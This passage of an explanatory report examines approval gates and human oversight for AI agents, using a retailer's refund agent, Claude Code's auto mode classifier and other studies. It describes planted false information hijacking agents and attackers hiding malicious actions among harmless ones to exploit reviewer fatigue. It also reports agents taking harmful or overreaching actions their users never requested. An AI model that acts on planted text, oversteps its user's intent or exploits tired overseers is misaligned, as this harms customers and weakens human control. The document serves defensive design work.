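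pS / (pS + (1 − p)(1 − C)).

Real detectors can be considerably worse than this. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on code comments, 702 from AI models and 225 from files last changed before 2021. Fast-DetectGPT had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 84%. Binoculars had a higher sensitivity, 79%, but a lower specificity, 68%. Putting these rates into the formula gives the following results.

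| True share of machine-made records | Correct flags, 90% detector | Correct flags, Fast-DetectGPT | Correct flags, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 19% | 12% |
| 20% | 69% | 53% | 38% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 71% |

Ji and colleagues chose each detector's threshold using the same comments they tested it on, so the detectors may do worse on new text. They also ran a code detector on eight software projects and found that the share of code it flagged fell overall between 2021 and 2025. AI coding tools were new in 2021, and Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 90% of developers used AI at work. Nobody knows who wrote the code, but false alarms seem a likelier explanation for the decline than developers giving up on AI.

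Detectors are better at estimating the share of notes that are machine-made than at judging a single note. If a detector flags 26% of the notes and has the 90% rates above, the true share is (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 20%. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to estimate that AI wrote over 30% of new Python functions by US developers at the end of 2024. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) treats a detector's score as a noisy measurement rather than a label. It measures the errors of six detectors partly on 30 collections of web pages from before capable language models existed, where any flag must be a false alarm. The retailer could measure false alarms the same way, using notes from before it had the agent, and then estimate how many later notes are machine-made. The gate still could not use that estimate to decide about a particular refund.

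### Living with unknown origins

The simplest option is to choose a cut-off date and mark the origin of everything older as unknown. A natural choice is the day each program gets its own database account, because the system can label changes reliably from then on. The labels should apply to individual fields. Otherwise, when a clerk corrects the phone number on a six-year-old order, the whole order, including any old notes, will look like new information from staff.

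Another option is to quarantine unknown data, keeping it where the agent cannot act on it until someone has checked it. This suits small and dangerous categories such as refund limits, but quarantining ten years of order notes would stop much of the agent's work. A rule about missing evidence can also be far stricter than its author expects. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, built a gate that blocked any case whose file lacked a required type of source. The gate worked on Salas's own cases. In a first test on synthetic files prepared separately, it caught every incomplete file but also blocked every complete one.

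Checking data when someone first needs it avoids much of this work. Suppose the retailer has bank details of unknown origin for 60,000 customers, and checking one customer's details costs $2 (the figures here are invented). Checking them all would cost $120,000. If 9,000 of those customers are due a bank refund in the first year, checking each at that point would cost $18,000. The retailer would never pay to check the details of customers who do not come back. The check has to use an independent source, because the phone number in the same unverified record might belong to whoever entered false details.

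New data can be given labels that stay with it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that every memory an AI agent saves include its source type, time, author, supporting evidence, any transformation such as summarising, confidence level and update history. Even one sentence can have several sources. *LMLineage* (2026) analysed a real session and attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's request and 28% to the model.

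### Keeping labels attached

The main objection to labels is that they disappear when someone copies or summarises the data. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, reports that provenance is usually the first thing lost when an agent condenses its memories. The retailer's agent might read five messages in which a customer insists on keeping the coat, then save the summary "Customer is entitled to keep the coat". When the agent reads that summary a month later, nothing shows that the claim came from the customer.

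*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes working software in which the step that merged memories rebuilt their labels from a fixed list of fields. This silently dropped any field not on the list, including one that another team relied on. The developers now require the merging step to preserve this information and run an automatic test to check that it does.

*Remembering Through Change* (2026) proposes that each summary keep links to archived originals. It proves that a reader can always trace a summary back to its sources, as long as the archive and links are intact. The proof does not cover the summary's accuracy, but the retailer's gate could at least use the links to determine that the five messages came from the customer.

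A label also has no effect unless something acts on it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared two ways of using labels, showing them to an AI model and enforcing them through a gate outside the model. Six models each worked as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, repeated five times with different data. Some documents they read contained planted information, such as a false account number for a supplier, and later requests depended on it. The table shows how often the planted information caused a wrong action.

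| Model | No labels | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the labels was almost enough for four of the models. Motwani still favours enforcement, because an organisation may not know in advance how its model will respond to the labels, and an update could change that response.

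Even when nobody had planted anything, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the assistants completed correctly without involving the user. That share fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. Each legitimate fact from an outside document needed one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. After that, the system treated the fact as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent uses, not on how many requests it handles. This helps a retailer whose agent deals with the same suppliers every day more than it helps one-time customers.

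Without enforcement, careful models asked more questions. When the system merged a trusted entry with an untrusted one, it gave the result the lower level of trust. A user's answer could therefore become untrusted at the next merge, and the model would ask again. With Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges were about something the user had already supplied. The enforced version avoided this by never merging trusted and untrusted entries.

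Labels also help with repairs. When Motwani withdrew the documents containing planted information, the labeled systems removed every item that came from them. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained, depending on the model. Motwani did not measure how much legitimate information the labeled systems also removed. Salas's system also records which tasks depend on which facts and policies. After a policy changed, it repeated 3 tasks across three runs, while a system without those records repeated all 18.

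The planted texts in Motwani's study were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. The enforced gate also relied on a simulated user to confirm doubtful facts. With Llama, which proposed acting on the planted information every time, the attacks succeeded in 5% of cases when the user approved one bad request in ten, and in 15% when the user approved half of them.

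## Choosing who or what approves an action

How well any approval gate works depends on who or what makes the decision, as Motwani's tests with a simulated user showed. The retailer can assign this decision to a person, a fixed rule, an automated classifier (a program, often an AI model, that judges whether an action is likely to be harmful), or a combination of these.

A fixed rule would refuse the $180 refund on a $120 coat whatever the reason. A supervisor can call the delivery company and find out whether the retailer owes the customer the extra $60. A classifier that reads the customer's messages might allow the refund because they include a complaint about a ruined delivery, but it can't check whether the complaint is true.

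| Approver | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Can look for facts that are not in the system | Slow, and tends to approve out of habit when requests are frequent |
| Fixed rule | Gives the same answer every time, almost instantly | Refuses legitimate exceptions and allows any harm its author did not foresee |
| Automated classifier | Can judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for | Makes mistakes that are hard to predict |
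| Combination | One approver can catch what another misses | Depends heavily on who can overrule whom |

### The Claude Code experiment

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier makes these decisions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment comparing the two.

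A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

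Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline in testers' refusals is usually called approval fatigue.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. We can use these figures to calculate how two combinations would have performed.

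| Who decides | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tester alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both, and either can refuse | 943 | 89.6% |
| Both, and the tester can release what the classifier blocks | 137 | 13.0% |

Adding a person to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. Letting that person release blocked commands would have removed most of the classifier's benefit. The last row is probably too pessimistic because a warning from the classifier might make people look harder, but the experiment did not test that.

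People and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. A second approver therefore adds less than it would if their mistakes were independent. When Google calculated the effect of requiring a second person's approval, it assumed that the colleague would catch half of all mistakes, which looks optimistic for reviewers like these.

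### How developers use permission prompts

Anthropic also published figures from real use, in which users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Most of the commands in those prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Many users have also set up ways to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. When a check interrupts people too often, they look for a way around it, as some train drivers did when they reset an automatic brake and carried on.

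Past approvals are a poor guide to what people want. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A tool that learned from those clicks which prompts to drop might drop some that people had approved out of tiredness rather than trust.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. A developer with a live database to protect might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product, and a low human score supports its decision to change the default. Still, even if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 54%, well below the classifier's 89%.

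The decline during sessions is less certain than the overall gap. Testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the decline.

An experiment that counts only dangerous commands cannot show how often the classifier blocks legitimate ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when manual approval was still the default, reports a false block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. It also reports a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

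In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission for the agent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

In a second comparison, an AI model graded the harm in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been working on more delicate systems, where the same mistake does more harm.

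Hostile attacks are a separate problem. The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models through planted text succeeded in auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of the security results. Willison doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to install a package that secretly steals data, because installing packages is routine.

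### The review load for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer sends 5% of the agent's 12,000 daily changes to a person, and each takes two minutes to review. These invented figures give 600 reviews and 20 hours of work a day. If three of the 600 changes are harmful, reviewers with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% would stop about 0.4 of them a day, while a classifier with an 89% catch rate would stop about 2.7. The classifier would stop about 830 more a year.

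At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, human review would cost $600 a day, or about $1,500 for each harmful action stopped. That may be reasonable to prevent a leak of bank details but not a $60 overpayment. A reviewer who spent the full two minutes on each request would reach the fiftieth after an hour and 40 minutes. If the catch rate then stayed at 5%, the reviewers would stop about one harmful action a week.

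The catch rates come from coding commands, and refunds may be easier or harder to judge. The calculation also assumes that all the harmful actions are among the 5% the retailer selects for review. Any outside that 5% would go through unreviewed.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review their actions, and warns that it can start unnoticed long before anything fails. The retailer's queue would keep moving, and its log would show a human approval for every refund, even if reviewers could no longer keep up.

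Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to argue that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. After ℓ reviews it is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. A guard program scored each action's risk and either allowed it or sent it to the reviewer.

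| Reviews before fatigue begins (*C*) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard sends too few actions to the reviewer, it allows dangerous ones itself, but if it sends too many, the reviewer gets tired and approves dangerous ones. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan did not test it on people. Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that reviewers get worse, but its testers caught only about 17% at the start, whereas Turan assumes a reviewer who catches everything at first.

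Attackers could exploit this fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the tired reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. Someone trying to defraud the retailer could similarly submit dozens of small, valid claims before a false one.

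Reviewers may also disagree about what is harmful. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic one judged 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real supervisors may agree more often, but the retailer should still write down which exceptions they can approve.

### A drug alert that doctors could not easily ignore

Hospitals have had similar trouble with drug-ordering software, which shows so many warnings that doctors stop reading them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one large hospital system in which 53,106 alerts a month interrupted staff caring for inpatients and took up about 71 hours of their time, or just under five seconds per alert. It also cites research in which staff ignored as many as 96% of alerts.

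In a study published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a warning that was much harder to dismiss. It appeared when a doctor tried to order both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. The warning, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop," blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

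The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to receive this warning or the usual one, which involved a pharmacist. They counted a warning as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

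The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, none of them came to harm. The board had initially rejected the trial because it thought the new warning was so obviously better that giving the control group the usual one would be unethical.

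The trial assigned clinicians at random, so it is good evidence that a near-hard stop changes what people do. But it measured prescriptions, so it does not show whether the stop would have prevented enough bleeding to outweigh the delays. Hospitals still have reason to keep ordinary alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing.

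The retailer could repeat the board's mistake if it counted only the bad refunds its gate stopped. It should also find out what happened to customers whose refunds the gate blocked, and give them a quick way to reach someone who can override it. Even a well-founded rule can have regular exceptions. About 300 patients a year at the Pennsylvania hospitals still received both drugs, some for good reasons.

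### Approval by managers and committees

Many companies require a senior manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board, to approve changes to live software. Survey evidence suggests that this is no safer than approval by a colleague on the same team.

In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, a Google-backed survey of people who build and run software, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation had formal external approval. DORA found no evidence that such approval reduced the share of changes that failed. Its explanation is that slow approvals lead teams to release work in larger, riskier batches. Forsgren, Humble and Kim, in *Accelerate*, call external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

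DORA's survey questioned people at one point in time, so it cannot show whether approval boards cause poor performance or whether companies set them up after a run of failures. DORA says organisations often add approvals in response to problems. It found respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so they may not be typical. Its measure of performance also includes how quickly and how often teams release software, so any approval that takes time will worsen the score, even if it prevents accidents.

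*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the FCA, a British financial regulator, uses the records of a sample of financial firms to examine more than a million changes they made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

Major changes are more complex, so their higher incident rate does not mean that boards cause incidents. A board might also improve proposals before formal submission, but one that never refuses anything is hard to justify as an approval step. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer incidents, so the records don't suggest that oversight is useless.

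DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends review by a colleague, supported by automated tests, with extra attention for high-risk changes. This seems sensible even if the survey does not prove it, because a colleague is more likely to understand the change. For the retailer's repair scripts, the best approver is probably another engineer who knows the orders database. A committee that meets every Thursday would delay the repairs and might not notice a wrong date.

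### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four incidents of the most serious type in one week. One lasted six hours and prevented shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises news reports based on internal documents. According to the Financial Times, a document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned to introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

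The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews for each change.

Amazon disputes this account. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause was unrelated to AI: its systems had let an engineer's error affect more than it should have. Amazon also said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* notes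 that this was Amazon's second public rebuttal of the newspaper in three weeks. The first concerned an outage at its cloud business, AWS. The Stack reports that AWS responded to that outage by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Public evidence does not settle who is right about the sign-off rule. If Amazon's version is correct, a rule for AI-written code would not have covered the incident, because an engineer made the mistake after taking bad advice. A senior reviewer might have noticed that the wiki was out of date, or might have relied on the same page. Such a rule also depends on engineers to say when they have used AI. Whichever version is correct, a limit on how much one change can affect would have helped without relying on anyone to notice the mistake.

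### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who review an agent's actions get less practice at the underlying work, so their skills fade and they notice less. New staff may never learn the work. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

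Reviewer fatigue may create a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise while it works. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but note that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it came with one. A third is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that regulations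 require oversight now.

Skill loss is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. The paper draws on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, which suggests tiredness or habit rather than lost skill. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and count how many planted errors they caught. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research in this field is conceptual or based on artificial tasks.

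The retailer could avoid skill loss with little effort by having each supervisor handle a few returns a week without the agent. Otherwise, in five years some supervisors might have approved thousands of refunds without ever working one out themselves.

### Asking people less often and giving them more to go on

The simplest way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for fewer approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. It also describes a feature of Amazon's agent platform that lets the person change an action's details as well as accept or reject it. With such a feature, a supervisor could reduce a $180 refund to $120 instead of having to overpay the customer or refuse the refund.

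People can also review a whole plan or batch at once. A manager could approve the night's returns as a single list, with the total and the ten largest refunds at the top. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that users read them more carefully than single prompts. But users may often reject a plan because they want something done differently, rather than because they noticed a danger. The agent may also depart from the plan after someone approves it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents stay within their permissions but do more than they were asked to. The gate should therefore check that each refund matches the approved list.

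An approver also needs information that the agent has not selected or explained. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's reasoning or its tools' output. The agent therefore can't influence the decision with a claim such as "the user already approved this", and text planted in a web page never reaches the classifier. But without this information, the classifier can't distinguish details the agent looked up from ones it invented.

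The retailer could not copy this design exactly. In Claude Code, the user can authorise actions, so their messages are good evidence of what the agent may do. The refund agent takes its requests from customers, who cannot authorise their own refunds. Its classifier would need to compare each request with the payment, the warehouse's records and the retailer's policy.

For some actions, the system should not offer an approval button. Auto mode's classifier should never approve "hard denies", such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The retailer could block the agent from sending one customer's bank details to another, because there is no good reason to do so. Refunds above the original payment are sometimes legitimate, so the agent needs a way to refer them to a person for approval.

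Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating approvers from anyone who benefits when an action goes ahead, and removing productivity targets that discourage careful review. The retailer should not have refunds approved by a supervisor whose bonus depends on how many cases they close. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch around 14% of them, the retailer could estimate that rate to within about five percentage points by planting 200 refunds. It should tell staff about the tests and avoid using the results to rank them, or reviewers may concentrate on spotting the tests.

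With these changes, fixed rules would handle the clear cases, and a classifier would check the agent's remaining actions. If the classifier had Anthropic's 0.4% false block rate, it would wrongly stop at most 48 of the 12,000 changes a day. It would also stop about 2.7 of the three harmful ones. People would then review about 51 cases a day instead of 600, and about one in 19 would be harmful instead of one in 200. At five minutes each, the reviews would take a little over four hours.

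The reviewers could still undo most of the benefit. If they released harmful refunds as readily as the testers approved dangerous commands, about 2.3 of the 2.7 would go through. Before releasing a refund, a supervisor should therefore have to confirm the reason from an independent source, such as the delivery company's record of the damage, and enter it in the log.

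## Moving from watching to blocking in a live system

After choosing its rules and approvers, the retailer still has to switch the gate on in a system that makes 40,000 changes a day. If the gate starts blocking everywhere at once, one mistake in its rules could stop legitimate refunds in every shop. It is safer to introduce the gate in stages and set conditions for starting each one.

| Stage | What the gate does | What must be true first |
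|---|---|---|
| Log only | Records each request and who made it | Engineers have listed the known routes, and logging does not noticeably slow the system |
| Shadow mode | Applies its rules and records what it would have blocked | The log has every field the rules need and agrees with the payment company's statement |
| Blocking for volunteers | Refuses actions by a few teams | The gate has passed an acceptance test, and other programs can cope with a refusal |
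| Blocking by default | Refuses actions on every route, with an emergency override | Engineers have fixed the volunteers' problems, and enough staff are available to correct wrong refusals |
| Removal of exceptions | Applies its rules to work that was exempt | Whoever relied on the exception has another way to do the work |

### What shadow mode can and cannot find

Suppose the payment record for an order leaves out any amount paid by gift card. A gate that compares refunds with that record would wrongly refuse many refunds to customers who used gift cards. In shadow mode, the gate only logs these refusals, so an engineer can correct the rule before any customer notices.

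The shadow log can show refusals that a live gate would not make, because the actions it flags still go ahead. Suppose a customer pays $120 for a coat and $30 for a hat, and a clerk refunds $180 for the coat. The gate records that it would have refused. When the customer returns the hat a week later, the refunds already exceed the $150 paid, so the gate records another refusal. If the gate had been blocking, the clerk would probably have corrected the coat refund to $120, and the gate would have allowed the $30 refund for the hat.

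Shadow mode also doesn't show how people and programs react to a refusal. The nightly batch might crash at the first refusal and leave the rest of the queue unpaid. The AI agent might reword its request and try again, and a clerk might split a large refund in two. Engineers can test the programs by sending them refusals on a copy of the system, but they will learn how clerks react mostly from the volunteers.

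### The acceptance test

Before the gate blocks anything, the retailer needs to know the gate's false block rate and miss rate. Shadow mode works well for measuring false blocks because legitimate actions are plentiful and staff can review the ones the gate would have stopped.

At a false block rate of 0.5%, a gate checking 40,000 actions a day would stop about 200 legitimate ones. At the earlier invented cost of $10 in staff time each, these wrong refusals would cost the retailer $730,000 a year. The retailer expected the gate to save $260,000 a year after running costs, so it would instead lose $470,000 a year. To break even, before counting the cost of building the gate, it would have to keep wrong refusals to about 71 a day, or just under 0.2% of actions.

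More than nine in ten refusals would also be mistakes, even if the gate caught every oversized or duplicate refund. The earlier figures imply about 14 oversized refunds a day and, if duplicates average $60, about five duplicates. Staff would soon get used to releasing whatever the gate stopped.

The retailer should also break the false blocks down by route and customer type. If all 200 came from the nightly batch, the gate would be wrongly blocking 3.6% of the batch's work, which the 0.5% average would not show.

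The miss rate is harder to measure because harmful actions are rare and nobody has a complete list of them. The retailer can plant some and count how many the gate catches. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance that the gate catches all of *n* independent planted actions is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the gate catches all 60 planted actions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 4.9%. With any higher miss rate, the gate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 60.

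| Planted actions | Upper bound if the gate catches all | Upper bound if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The bound applies only to actions like those planted. Planting 60 oversized refunds doesn't measure how often refunds for coats that were never returned would be missed. The 60 may not even count as separate tests, because a fixed rule that refuses a $180 refund on a $120 coat will refuse it every time. Variety therefore matters more than quantity, though it makes the results for each type less certain. With 15 planted actions on each of the four routes, catching every one still allows a miss rate of up to 18% on any one route.

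Someone who did not build the gate should design the planted actions, using real past errors where possible. Planted refunds will actually go out in shadow mode, so they should go to accounts the retailer controls. The retailer should repeat part of the test after turning on blocking, because a gate can record the right decision and still fail to enforce it.

### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

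Google's safe proxies control the commands that administrators run. A separate check, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), controls which programs Borg will start on Google's machines. BAB, which Google first described publicly in December 2019, is meant to stop an employee acting alone, or an attacker with an employee's stolen account, from running unreviewed code that can read users' data.

Google Cloud gives a fuller account, last updated in May 2024. The owners of each service write a policy that sets out which code and settings may run under the service's identity. Changing the policy is itself a code change that needs review. By default, the policy has three requirements:

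- Google must be able to trace the program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code must come from a specified place in Google's repository, which generally means that another engineer has reviewed it.
- Settings supplied when the program starts must go through the same process, so nobody can change what reviewed code does by adding an unreviewed option.

When someone submits a new job, Borg's central controller queries BAB to check whether the job meets the policy. The controller issues the job's cryptographic credentials only after this check, even if the person submitting the job has permission to run it. The check is hard to avoid because a job without credentials can't prove its identity to other services.

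A job can pass this check and later stop complying, for example if its owners tighten the policy while it is running, so BAB checks running jobs at least once a day. If a job does not comply, BAB notifies the service's owners but leaves the job running. BAB is therefore a gate when a job starts and a monitor afterwards. This is a reasonable compromise, because stopping a running service over an outdated policy could cause an outage.

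In an emergency, an engineer can bypass the gate with a special flag and a written justification. BAB logs the justification with a snapshot of the code and notifies both Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. Engineers can also use the override to deploy software if BAB itself fails. The override allows quick recovery and leaves a good record, but it can't prevent a dishonest employee from misusing it, because the notification arrives only after the code has started.

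Some exemptions are permanent. Services without sensitive data may use a looser policy or turn BAB off, and others can do so in rare cases with an approved exception. A service can also opt out of blocking with an adequate justification, though the daily checks continue. Google uses other controls for work that does not suit review before every run, such as repeated experiments with machine-learning code.

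Before making BAB compulsory, Google found a handful of volunteer service owners who would benefit immediately and were willing to give feedback. It then set up a formal change management team and identified a person in each product team who was accountable for the switch. Google Cloud says finding these accountable people affected the success rate more than anything else.

The retailer could copy that approach, but its volunteers should include at least one team with awkward cases. A shop that sells only socks will rarely need to refund more than the original payment, while the team that handles damaged furniture may need to every day. If the first volunteers make 800 changes a day, a 0.5% false block rate would wrongly refuse about four a day, few enough for an engineer to discuss each one with the clerk involved.

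Google also had an easier starting point than most companies, because most of its teams already used the same code repository, review process, build system and deployment system, and code review was normal. A company whose departments all release software differently would have to standardise some of this first. Google's account doesn't say how many bad deployments BAB has stopped or how often engineers use the override, so it is better evidence that such a rollout is possible than of how much harm BAB prevents.

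### Emergency overrides for the refund gate

The retailer's override could let a duty manager turn off one rule on one route for an hour. The daily cap on total refunds would stay in force, so a mistake during that hour could not cost millions. The AI agent should have no access to the override. The log should be on a separate system so it still works when the gate is down.

Staff should practise using the override before blocking becomes the default. Otherwise, they may discover during an outage that the only person with the password is away. The retailer should also count how often managers use the override. Five uses in a week for the same reason suggest that the rule is wrong, and correcting the rule is better than letting managers get used to switching it off.

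### Checks that never start blocking

A team can put off blocking indefinitely, because there is always another false alarm to investigate. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) describes how Google started Binary Authorization in dry-run mode, another name for shadow mode. This revealed problems such as outdated software without disrupting live services. But non-compliant software could still go live, so the operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them.

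Google now typically starts blocking on new projects after only a brief dry run to confirm that the rules are correct. New projects have no old habits or undocumented scripts that blocking could disrupt. For existing systems, Lees and Chuvakin still recommend starting with a dry run and using its logs to make those systems compliant. They suggest first requiring only that all live software come from the approved build system, and adding other requirements later. They also advise writing policies for a whole part of the organisation, so that the policies apply to new projects automatically.

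With email, many organisations can get stuck before the blocking stage. DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of an internet domain, such as example.com, tell other mail servers what to do with messages that falsely claim to come from it. The owner can choose "none" (take no action), "quarantine" (treat as spam) or "reject", and can ask for reports on messages that fail the check. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with "none" and reports, because mistakes in the owner's settings can make genuine mail fail, and then moving to "reject".

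Many domains with a DMARC policy never move from monitoring to blocking. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin examined the million most popular domains in July 2026 and found 458,467 with a DMARC policy. Only 46.9% of these had a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing mail, and the share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. A month is too short to establish a trend, and new policies that start at "none" (monitoring only) could explain the fall. Länge and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which almost 75% of policies were set to "none", so enforcement has probably grown since then, although the samples differ.

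This is partly because outside pressure stopped at the first step. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring large senders to publish a DMARC policy, but they accepted "none". Berezin credits the requirement with a clear rise in the number of policies and notes that many owners went no further. About 90,700 domains, a fifth of those with a policy, publish "none" without an address for reports. Their owners are in effect running in shadow mode without a log, so they could wait for years without learning whether blocking was safe.

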